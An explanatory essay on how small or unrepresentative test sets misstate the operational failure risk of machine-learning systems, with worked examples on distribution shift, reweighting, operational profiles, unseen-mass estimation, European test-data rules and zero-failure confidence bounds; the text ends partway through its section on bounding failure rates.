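# Test sets that are too small or unlike real use: why measured performance can misstate operational risk

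## How test results and the risk in use come apart

Before an automated system goes into use, its developers usually test it on cases whose right answers they know and report how often it failed. The system may be an image classifier, a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, a self-driving car or a chatbot. Buyers and regulators then treat the reported rate as a forecast of how often the system will fail in use. *Validation is not enough* describes this habit in clinical AI, where people take a good score on past patient records as evidence that the model will stay reliable on the ward.

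A test result can misstate the risk in use even when the test was run honestly and scored correctly. A small test can miss failures by chance, and even a large one can consist of easier cases than the system will meet later. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, of which 81% were less accurate on data from outside sources and nearly a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC. AUC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The paper attributes the losses mainly to different scanners, imaging protocols and patients. For general-purpose AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate practical usefulness. Judging explanations like these requires separating chance from a changed mix of cases, which takes a few definitions.

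### Loss, risk and the two distributions

A loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome of one case is. The simplest loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. More detailed losses assign different values to different harms. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, gives the example of a pedestrian detector. Missing a person is catastrophic and braking when nobody is there is less serious, but the usual losses count the two errors equally.

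Risk is the expected loss per case, which is the sum of each possible case's loss multiplied by its probability. With the 1-or-0 loss, the risk is the failure rate. Risk therefore depends on the distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different cases arise. The test risk is the expected loss under the test distribution, from which test cases are drawn. The operational risk is the expected loss under the operational distribution, which describes the cases that arise in use. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

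Testers never observe either risk directly. They observe the average loss over the cases they ran, called the empirical risk. This is a fair estimate of the test risk if each case is drawn independently from the test distribution, so that its probabilities don't depend on the other cases. A thousand video frames from one evening's drive are not independent, because they share the same rain and street lamps, and they carry far less information than a thousand frames from a thousand drives. The system must also be independent of the test set. Developers who adjust a model until it does well on particular test images lower its failure rate on those images, but perhaps not on others.

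Suppose that a system for recognising objects in road images fails on 1% of day images and on 10% of night images. Night images make up 5% of the test distribution and 40% of the operational distribution. Then:

- test risk = 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%
- operational risk = 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%

The system and its day and night failure rates are the same in both lines, and only the mix of day and night images differs. The gap of 3.15 points is the difference in the share of night images (0.35) times the difference between the night and day failure rates (9 points). Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, proves the same product rule for an environment that switches between calm and crisis. The gap is zero if the two mixes match or if the system does equally well in both conditions. A tester who cannot learn the operational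 mix can therefore still learn something useful by measuring how much performance differs between conditions.

### Splitting the gap into three parts

The people who use the system experience neither of these risks. They experience the realised loss, the average over the finite number of uses that actually occur. Its distance from the test average splits exactly into three parts, because the terms in between cancel:

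realised loss − test average = (test risk − test average) + (operational risk − test risk) + (realised loss − operational risk)

Suppose testers run a system on 200 images and it fails on 2, a test average of 1%. In use, it then fails on 4 of 50 images, a realised rate of 8%. The gap of 7 percentage points breaks down as follows.

| Part of the gap | In the example | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
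| Error from too few tests (test risk − test average) | 1.45 − 1.00 = 0.45 points | More test cases |
| Difference between the distributions (operational risk − test risk) | 4.60 − 1.45 = 3.15 points | Test cases closer to those in use |
| Chance variation over a finite number of uses (realised loss − operational risk) | 8.00 − 4.60 = 3.40 points | More uses |

These numbers are not unusual. With a test risk of 1.45%, a test of 200 images gives two or fewer failures about 44% of the time. With an operational risk of 4.6%, 50 uses give four or more failures about 20% of the time. For independent cases, the typical size of a chance error (its standard deviation) is √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the failure rate and n is the number of cases. This is about 0.85 percentage points for the 200 tests and 3 points for the 50 uses. Testing 20,000 images instead of 200 would reduce the typical chance error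 in the test to less than 0.1 points, but it would not change the 3.15-point difference caused by the different mix. Confidence bounds don't account for that difference either, because they limit only the error from too few tests.

Each part can also be negative, so the parts can offset one another. For example, a test on images that are easier than those in real use may still give the right figure if the system happens to do unusually badly on the sample.

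Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split a measured gap in a similar way. They built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. Because the study compared two test sets rather than a test with a period of use, its split has no term for chance variation in use. It instead includes an "adaptivity gap", the unfair advantage a model gains when its developers tune it on the old test images. Recht and colleagues could rule out chance because, with 10,000 new images, the sampling error was at most about one point at 95% confidence. Tuning also looked unlikely to be the cause, since the later models, whose developers had had the most opportunity to tune, lost slightly less than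 the earlier ones. The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions of the old and new images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of that difference to the way Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones. The match was based on the share of annotators who agreed that the label fitted the picture. Each share rested on only a few annotators, and the pool of candidate images was harder to recognise than ImageNet, so a candidate's high share was more likely to be due to chance. The matched images were therefore harder to recognise than their shares suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop. The new images were still different, so the original diagnosis stands. But even a careful team that set out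 to copy a distribution and checked the match missed by enough to lower measured accuracy by several points.

### When there are only a few uses

Chance variation in use is easy to overlook because nobody can do anything about it during testing. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) treats it as a separate safety concern. Learning theory relies on laws of large numbers, under which the average loss approaches the risk as the number of cases grows. Varshney points out that a deployed system handles only a finite number of cases, and that the average loss over those cases may be much larger than the risk, even for the best possible model. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) repeats the argument nearly word for word.

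The terms in both papers can mislead. Varshney's "test set" is the finite set of cases that the system meets in deployment, not the cases developers tried it on beforehand. His "operational risk" is the average loss over those deployment cases, which is the realised loss as defined above. His "true risk" is an expected value, and it equals the operational risk as defined above if the system meets cases from the distribution he has in mind. Delseny and colleagues also give "test error" as another name for operational performance, and *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) still uses "test data" for the unlabelled cases on which someone is about to deploy a model. Readers therefore have to check what each term means before judging a claim such as "operational risk exceeds test error".

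If a diagnostic model has a true failure rate of 1% and a clinic uses it on 20 patients, the chance of no failures is 0.99^20, or about 82%, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. A single failure among 20 patients is a realised rate of 5%, five times the true rate. Among a thousand such clinics, about 180 would see a rate of 5% or more and about 820 would see no failures. The realised loss can therefore be lower than expected as well as "much larger", as Varshney puts it, and it averages 1% across all the clinics. Similarly, a developer who tested this model on 20 patients would report no failures about four times out of five.

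This matters more to the clinic, which has 20 patients, than to the vendor, which may have two million and whose realised rate will therefore be very close to the expected one. Varshney concludes that the maximum error matters more than the average for a model used on only a handful of patients. That seems right for the clinic and even more so for the patient, who gets one prediction.

Over very many uses, chance variation becomes small relative to the total number of failures, so that number can be predicted from the right failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability per query to get the expected number of failures, which it calls "operational risk", another meaning of the term. The formula assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. For a million road images,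 it gives 14,500 failures at the test risk per image and 46,000 at the operational risk per image, and chance explains almost none of the difference at that scale.

### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

All of these calculations treat the probabilities as known. Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty. The distinction comes from safety engineering, where Möller and Hansson (2008) used it in *Principles of engineering safety* to make sense of 24 common design principles. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities of the outcomes are known. Under epistemic uncertainty, those probabilities are unknown or only partly known because we lack knowledge that we could in principle obtain.

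Varshney describes two ways training data can fail to represent real use. The samples may come from a distribution other than the true one, possibly one that nobody can identify. Even samples from the true distribution may leave large regions empty, because cases there are rare. Test data can have the same two problems.

In the road-image example, an operator who knows that 40% of images will come at night faces a risk of 4.6%. A second operator knows only that the share will be either 10% or 70%, depending on which customers sign up, so the failure rate will be either 1.9% or 7.3%. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists think probabilities can capture all uncertainty. They would assign odds to the two possibilities, and at even odds the expected loss per use is again 4.6%. But over a million uses, the first operator will see a failure rate close to 4.6%, and the second almost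 certainly will not. More uses won't average out the second operator's uncertainty, because every use shares the same unknown mix. Only information about the customers would help, and reporting the 4.6% figure alone would hide the need for it.

Such information can be hard to get in advance. Poudel tested the product rule on 25 years of stock-index data. When Poudel computed the penalty from the share of crisis periods that actually followed, it tracked the real gaps fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Estimates from the training data alone showed no significant correlation with the gaps.

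Varshney expects uncertainty to matter most in what he calls Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, lending and sentencing, where predictions are few and consequential. In Type B applications, such as choosing news stories for a web portal, mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful. This division is now somewhat dated, because a chatbot that answers health questions for millions of people combines the scale of Type B with the stakes of Type A.

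### From the test distribution to the operational one

An evaluator who does know both mixes can compute the operational risk from the test distribution. Write p(z) for the probability of case z in the test, q(z) for its probability in operation, and ℓ(z) for the loss on it. Then:

operational risk = Σ q(z) ℓ(z) = Σ p(z) × [q(z) / p(z)] × ℓ(z)

The second step multiplies and divides each term by p(z), which leaves the value unchanged. The result is an average over the test distribution, with each loss weighted by the density ratio q(z)/p(z), which is how many times more likely the case is in operation than in the test.

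The density ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8 for night images and 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, for day images. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.63 × 1% + 0.05 × 8 × 10% = 0.6% + 4% = 4.6%, which matches the operational risk calculated earlier. This calculation assumes that night images in the test are similar to those in operation. If the test nights were all clear and the operational nights are often wet, the 10% no longer applies, and the evaluator has to divide the cases more finely.

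The identity holds only if every case that can occur in operation can also occur in the test. Otherwise, the ratio's denominator is zero for the missing cases. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that the weight for such a case would have to be infinite. Suppose operation consists of 60% day images, 37% night images and 3% images in fog, but the test distribution has no fog. The weighted average then gives 0.6% + 3.7% = 4.3%, which covers only 97% of use. Fog could add between 0 and 3 percentage points, and reweighting the day and night images cannot narrow that range.

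The condition concerns what can occur in the test, so it can hold even if no night images turn up. If each image has a 5% chance of being a night image, a test of 20 images has a 36% chance of containing none. Even a test of 1,000 images would include only about 50 night images, with about 5 failures among them, and those 5 failures would supply nearly nine-tenths of the corrected estimate. This dependence on a few failures is the main difficulty with reweighting in practice.

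### Three kinds of shift

Whether an evaluator can find the density ratio depends on what has changed. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift, but use a confusing variety of names for them.

**A shift in inputs**, or covariate shift, changes how often different inputs occur, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. A rise in the share of night images from 5% to 40% is an example, if the correct label for a given image doesn't change.

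**A shift in the frequency of outcomes**, also called label shift or prior probability shift, changes how common each outcome is but not what the cases with each outcome look like. Suppose a diagnostic model misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. If half of the patients in the test are sick, its failure rate is 6%. In a clinic where 5% are sick, the failure rate falls to 2.4%, but a positive result is less trustworthy. In the test, 98% of flagged patients were sick, compared with 70% in the clinic. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* therefore recommends that researchers recompute such figures for the prevalence they expect in use.

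**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, so that the same input goes with different outcomes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a model that learned from patients in Boston and moves to a hospital where doctors intervene earlier, so patients with the same readings would deteriorate less often.

When the inputs shift, the evaluator can estimate the ratio from unlabelled cases collected in operation. When the frequency of outcomes shifts, the evaluator needs the new frequencies. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is harder to deal with, because only fresh cases with known outcomes can reveal it. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which all cats become dogs overnight but the pictures stay the same, so the pictures alone would show no change.

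The data do not always show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a shift in inputs from a shift in the frequency of outcomes, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how the cases arise. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests asking about causes. The natural assumption is a change in the frequency of outcomes if the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, and a change in inputs if the inputs produce the outcome. A real event can involve more than one kind of shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because it disrupted models that predict how many patients a hospital will hold. But the same paper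 reports that people with milder illness stayed away, which is a change in who arrives.

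## Stating the claim and drawing test cases from the operating environment

A system's operational risk depends on who uses it and where. An evaluator therefore has to decide which uses a risk figure will describe, and what will count as a failure in them, before drawing any test cases.

### What the claim has to specify

A usable claim specifies the failure and its severity, the unit of use, the expected number of uses and the tolerable failure rate. "The model is 99.95% accurate" omits most of this. A much better claim is "The model will miss a treatable cancer in at most one of every 2,000 patients, and the clinic expects to screen 10,000 patients a year," because the clinic's managers can see that they would be accepting up to five missed cancers in an average year.

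Changing what counts as a failure can change a test's result even if the system stays the same. For a traffic-light classifier, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) separates the dangerous error of reading red as green from errors that only make the vehicle perform worse. If every error counts as a failure, the failure rate could fall while the dangerous errors become more common.

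The unit of use also matters. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of its replies and each conversation contains 20 replies. If the failures are independent, about 2% of conversations (1 − 0.999^20) contain at least one. If the failures all fall in the same few conversations, the share could be as low as 0.1%. The rate per reply therefore doesn't determine the rate per conversation, so an evaluator who cares about conversations should sample and score whole conversations.

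*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a limit of one failure per 100 million driving hours for road vehicles. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misread image caused a vehicle failure, the classifier could misread only about one image in 11 trillion. But the next image or another sensor corrects most misreadings before they cause a failure, so the limit for a vehicle can't simply be applied to one of its components.

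Dong and colleagues derive the tolerable failure rate of each component from the tolerable rate of accidents. A team of experts looks for hazards by applying guide words such as "too much" or "no" to each intended behaviour. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident, and uses it to divide the tolerable accident rate among the components. Suppose that an underwater vehicle hits an obstacle only if its image classifier and its sonar both miss it. If the tolerable rate is one collision per million obstacles and the sonar misses one in 1,000, the classifier may also miss one in 1,000, provided that the two miss obstacles independently. If both tend to miss small obstacles, these miss rates would produce more than one collision per million obstacles.

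Law and policy determine the tolerable accident rate. British law requires operators to make the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues found no accepted practice for setting this rate for systems with learned components, and considered average human performance a promising benchmark.

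The expected number of uses then determines what a tolerable rate means in practice. For n independent uses with failure rate r:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − r)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nr)

A failure rate of one in a million per query gives a 0.1% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 queries, but a 63% chance over a million. An operator who wants no more than a 5% chance of any failure in a million queries needs a rate of about one in 20 million. Whether that rate is worth requiring depends on how severe the failure is, since one rude reply in a million queries would be a very good result but one death probably would not.

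### Describing the operating environment

The next step is to list the conditions of use and estimate how often each occurs. Software engineers call the result an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described it as a quantitative account of how people will use a system and proposed that developers allocate their effort accordingly. Slides by Musa (1999) give part of a profile for a telephone service, in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%.

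Musa could start from a list of functions that programmers had written, but no such list exists for the situations an automated vehicle meets on the road. Its engineers start instead from the operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system for motorways in daylight and good weather. It describes an approach in which engineers divide the domain into an exhaustive catalogue of scenarios, such as merging onto a motorway or turning across a pedestrian crossing.

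A catalogue of scenarios is not enough to estimate a failure rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that an assessment of an automated vehicle also needs the probabilities of the scenarios. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), Wiesbrock adds a probability distribution to a structured description of the domain, draws test cases from that distribution and derives rules for when testing may stop. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, where timetables and track records should make the probabilities easier to find than they are for cars.

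Profiles are even harder to build for language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* says a profile may have to cover combinations of users' intentions, languages, expertise, earlier messages and types of document. The paper cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the expected score is 83.8%. If only 20% resemble the first, it is 62.3%. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the cited evaluation, which had not been measured in real use.

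If a log of past use exists, the evaluator can assign each entry to a condition and count the entries in each. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends defining conditions so that the cases within each are about equally difficult. For short logs, it uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which applies a range of prior assumptions instead of one. A condition that accounts for m of M logged uses then has an expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to the prior assumptions. With s = 2, a condition that appears twice in 50 uses has an expected share between 3.8% and 7.7%, while one that appears 200 times in 5,000 uses has an expected share between 4.00% and 4.04%. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior, so the evaluator also has to allow for chance error in the count, which is typically about 3 percentage points for a count of 2 out of 50.

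### From a profile to a test specification

Developers commonly collect one pool of data and split it into training and test cases. The two sets then resemble each other, but how closely they resemble the cases the system will meet in operation is unknown. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes treating the test data as the requirements specification. The customer and the developer would agree at the start on the conditions to test, the share of the test data for each condition, and the performance the system must reach. The paper's example is a classifier that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles.

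| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians to recognise | Vehicles to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The separate requirements prevent good results in one condition from offsetting bad ones in another. If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, a classifier that just meets the requirements misses 12% of them overall. A classifier that misses 5% by day and 22.5% by night has the same overall rate, but it fails the night-time requirement of at most 15%. Kuwajima and colleagues note that operational data change over time, so someone has to keep comparing the agreed shares with actual use.

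The National Academies ask for similar checks in each scenario, and say that the team that verifies the system should be separate from the teams that define and build it and should set its own requirements for collecting data. Several teams could also write requirements independently. Close agreement would suggest that the requirements are sound, but less strongly if the teams had similar training and experience, since they might all forget the same conditions.

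Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, go further and compute a failure rate from a profile. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and add up the contributions:

failure rate = Σ (cell's share of use) × (failure rate within the cell)

Their main example is a classifier of points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and assumed that every point in a cell has the same correct label. They gave the cells sides of 0.004 because points with different labels were at least 0.004013 apart. They estimated each cell's share of use by smoothing the positions of the existing data points, which takes little effort because it needs no correct labels. They estimated each cell's failure rate by running the classifier on random points inside it.

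A plain average over the cells gave a failure rate of 0.30%. Weighting the cells by use raised the estimate to 0.49%, because many of the points lay near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier made most of its errors.

The absolute figure is less convincing, because the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%. If the test points came from the operational distribution, as the method assumes its data do, then 1.8% is a direct estimate of the same failure rate and is almost four times as high. The gap may arise partly because many cells contain no data. Zhao and colleagues label these cells by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions, so a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong counts as correct. The published upper bound, also 0.49% after rounding, seems to contain an error. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the printed number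 matches adding 1.96 times the variance. Using the standard deviation gives a bound of about 0.9%.

Images also pose a problem of scale because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For two standard image collections, Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 8 and 16 dimensions, examined only the most-used cells and gave no error estimates. They say it is still difficult to build an accurate profile for such inputs.

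### Which samples support a failure rate

The failure rate in a random sample of logged uses is a fair estimate of the operational risk for the users and period the log covers, because every logged use has the same chance of selection. However, the log itself may be selective. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* notes that deployment records may contain few examples of important groups of tasks and that the feedback in them may be selective. For example, conversations that users flagged as bad are not a random sample of all conversations.

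A stratified sample takes a chosen number of cases from each scenario. An evaluator can use it to estimate the operational failure rate if they know each scenario's share of use and draw cases at random within each scenario. Suppose a vision system fails on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones, and fog makes up 1% of use. The operational failure rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.19%. On a test set of 500 clear and 500 foggy images, the system would fail in about 10.5% of cases, so the evaluator has to weight the two groups by their shares of use to estimate the operational rate.

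Such a test is worth running because it measures the failure rate in fog much more precisely. A random sample of 1,000 images would include about 10 foggy ones, and the typical chance error in their failure rate would be 13 percentage points. With 500 foggy images, that error is under 2 points. The error in the overall failure rate is slightly larger, about 0.44 points compared with 0.34, because the test includes fewer of the clear images that make up most real use.

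Hand-written hard cases cannot support a failure rate, because their writers choose cases they expect to cause trouble and nobody knows how likely each one was to enter the set. A system that fails on 30% of them could fail on 3% of actual uses or on one in a million. Dong and colleagues therefore distinguish testing to assess a system from testing to find its faults. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that a search for faults that ignores the operational profile is likely to waste effort on inputs that are unrealistic or very rare in use.

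Hard cases can still contribute to a risk estimate if someone finds out how common they are. If a system always fails in a condition that makes up 0.1% of use, its overall failure rate is at least 0.1%. Hard cases can also reveal a failure so severe that the developer has to fix it however rare it is.

### Estimating what the test has missed

Random samples tend to miss rare conditions. If a condition makes up 0.1% of use, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it entirely. An evaluator would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including it at least once, and one case provides very little information about how often the system fails under that condition.

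Deliberately covering every condition also soon becomes impractical. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision, and hazards can occur together. Ten features of a scene with four possible values each, such as four kinds of weather and four kinds of road, give more than a million combinations.

An evaluator can nevertheless estimate the unseen mass, the share of use made up of kinds of case absent from the sample. The method is due to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

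estimated unseen mass = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

If 40 kinds of case appear exactly once in a random sample of 1,000, the estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind is 4%. If each case is removed in turn and compared with the other 999, exactly 40 will be of a kind not found among them. That rate is a fair estimate of how often the next case would be new to a sample of 999.

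We can test the estimate on an invented environment in which 40 rare conditions each make up 0.1% of use and all other conditions are common. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing any given rare condition, so on average it misses about 15 of them, which together make up 1.5% of use. It also sees about 15 of them exactly once, so the formula gives the same 1.5%.

For large samples, the estimate's standard error is approximately √(N₁ − N₁²/n + 2N₂)/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, N₂ the number seen twice and n the number of cases. With N₁ = 40, N₂ = 15 and n = 1,000, the estimate is 4% and its standard error is 0.83 percentage points, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 4% + 1.645 × 0.83%, or about 5.4%. A second random sample gives a bound without this approximation. If 40 of its 1,000 cases belong to kinds absent from the first sample, the ordinary calculation for a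 proportion gives an upper bound of about 5.2% on the share of cases belonging to kinds the first sample missed.

The estimate depends on how the evaluator defines a kind. If road images are sorted only into day and night, no kind appears just once and the estimated unseen mass is zero. If only images that match in every pixel count as the same kind, every image is unique and the estimate is 100%. A useful definition groups cases on which the system should behave similarly, and the evaluator should fix it before counting. The method also needs cases sampled at random from operation. If the images come from a search engine, it estimates how often the search engine would return an unseen kind, not how often the system would encounter one on the road.

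The failure rate from a random test already allows for the kinds of scenario that did not appear, because the rare kinds that did appear represent them. An unseen mass of 4% should therefore not be added to that rate. The 4% matters if the evaluator uses the sample to compile a catalogue of scenarios and then tests each one. The catalogue omits the unseen kinds, which, like the missing fog in the road-image example, could add anywhere from 0 to 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

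The National Academies say it is an open question how to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a data set. The Good–Turing formula does not answer it, because an unseen 4% of use could consist of 40 kinds at 0.1% each or 40,000 kinds at one in a million each. To test whether a system recognises unfamiliar objects, developers use objects that they kept out of training. The result holds only if the unfamiliar objects it meets in use resemble those, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment.

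### The argument that image sets cannot be representative

Goldman and Tsotsos reject the practice of estimating a vision system's failure rate from a set of test images. They observe that most image sets are quota samples. The creators choose categories and often a number of images for each, then fill the quotas from search engines or by taking photographs. Because the images within each category are not chosen at random, they may be systematically easier or harder than those the system encounters in use.

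They express the resulting error with a formula from survey statistics. Let N be the number of possible images, n the number in the test, σ² the variance of correctness across all images, and ρ the correlation between being in the test and being an image that the system gets right. Then:

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Random selection makes ρ zero on average and extremely small in any one sample. For other selection methods, ρ is unknown and cannot be estimated from the test images. In the worst case, the mean squared error is about σ², however many images the test contains. Goldman and Tsotsos also work through a milder case in which the test includes half of all possible images and ρ² is 0.01. The typical error is still about 5 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that keeping the error within 5 points requires at least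 half of all possible images, which would be 5 × 10^19 images if there are 10^20.

This last step does not follow. Their own limit on ρ² is n/(N − n) for small samples, so with a million test images out of 10^20, ρ² cannot exceed about 10^−14. A value of 0.01 is possible only when the test includes a substantial fraction of all images, so it does not apply to smaller tests. The formula does show that a very small bias can matter, since a correlation of only 10^−8 would put the million-image test off by 5 points. But it cannot determine whether a particular image set has such a bias, because that depends on how its creators chose the images.

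The precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size, so the enormous number of possible images is also less of an obstacle than it seems. A sample of 1,000 random uses is as informative about a stream of 10^20 images as about a stream of a million. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples support an estimate, and give the example of every X-ray taken at one hospital over a year, provided that X-rays change little from year to year. They regard such cases as exceptions. They are right about public image collections, but an operator who records a system's inputs can often draw a random sample of them, at least for its own sites.

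Where no such record exists, the criticism stands. Even the careful copy of the ImageNet test set by Recht and colleagues shifted measured accuracy by several points. An error of that size may be acceptable when comparing two classifiers, but it is far too large to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to cases where someone must show that a failure rate is below a specific threshold. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead. This may expose a bad shortcut, such as recognising ships by the water around them, but it does not produce a failure rate either.

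### The argument that averages hide severe failures

In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021), Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues object to averages even when the test cases match actual use. The usual accuracy figure counts all cases, contexts and errors equally. Misreading a drinks can on the road counts the same as misreading a pedestrian, and a missed stop sign counts the same whether or not a cyclist is nearby. A system with 99% accuracy may therefore have a severe weakness in the remaining 1%. They recommend testing unusual cases and prioritizing those tests by how severe a failure would be.

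Part of this objection is about the choice of loss, not averaging. Suppose a misread can has a loss of 1 and a missed pedestrian a loss of 10,000. System A misreads cans in 1% of uses and misses a pedestrian in one use per million, so its risk is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. System B misreads cans in only 0.5% of uses but misses a pedestrian in ten uses per million, so its risk is 0.005 + 0.1 = 0.105. B has about half as many errors but about five times the risk, and an average with suitable losses shows this. Counting every use equally is also correct when the cases are a random sample of use, because this makes the average a rate.

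Measurement is the harder problem, because a random test of 1,000 uses has only a 1% chance of including even one of system B's missed pedestrians. In the other 99% of tests, B's result would reflect only its misread cans, and B would usually look better than A whatever losses the evaluator had chosen. Tests aimed at pedestrians in difficult conditions, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend, are much more likely to expose the weakness, but they do not show how often those conditions occur. An evaluator needs both kinds of test and an estimate of how common the difficult conditions are.

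An average failure rate can also hide which people the system fails. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a system that works perfectly for 99% of a population and always fails for the other 1%. Its 1% failure rate would satisfy a 5% limit, but choosing different losses would not make the result acceptable to the people it always fails. Separate limits on each group's failure rate would rule out such a system.

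The National Academies would have developers reduce the risk below the tolerable level across a range of possible scenario frequencies. The overall risk is an average of the risks in each scenario, weighted by frequency, so its highest value always occurs at an extreme of that range. If nothing is known about the frequencies, any one scenario could make up all use, so the system has to meet the limit in each scenario separately. This standard is strict, but the evaluator does not have to defend a forecast of how often each scenario will occur.

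### What European rules require of test data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the purpose requires. The article sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so a provider has to justify its own.

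These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain and to keep the test data separate from the training data. It also distinguishes two properties that are often both called "representative". A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers the operational design domain, and representative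 if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the inputs in use. A test with equal numbers of images from fine days and rainy nights could be complete without matching how often those conditions occur in use. A random sample of 1,000 uses could be representative but incomplete because it happens to include no fog.

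## Bounding the failure rate from a limited number of tests

If an evaluator draws test cases at random from the operational distribution, the test risk equals the operational risk, and any error in the measured failure rate comes from the limited number of tests. The evaluator cannot remove this error but can account for it with an upper confidence bound. If the testing were repeated many times, a 95% upper confidence bound would fall below the true failure rate no more than 5% of the time.

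### When a test finds no failures

If a system's failure rate is p and the n test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.299%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of 1,000-test sets would produce no failures.

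Taking logarithms gives a shortcut known as the rule of three. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. No failures in 1,000 tests gives a bound of about 0.3%, and no failures in 300 gives about 1%. The shortcut is less accurate for very small tests. For 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact formula gives 13.9%. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

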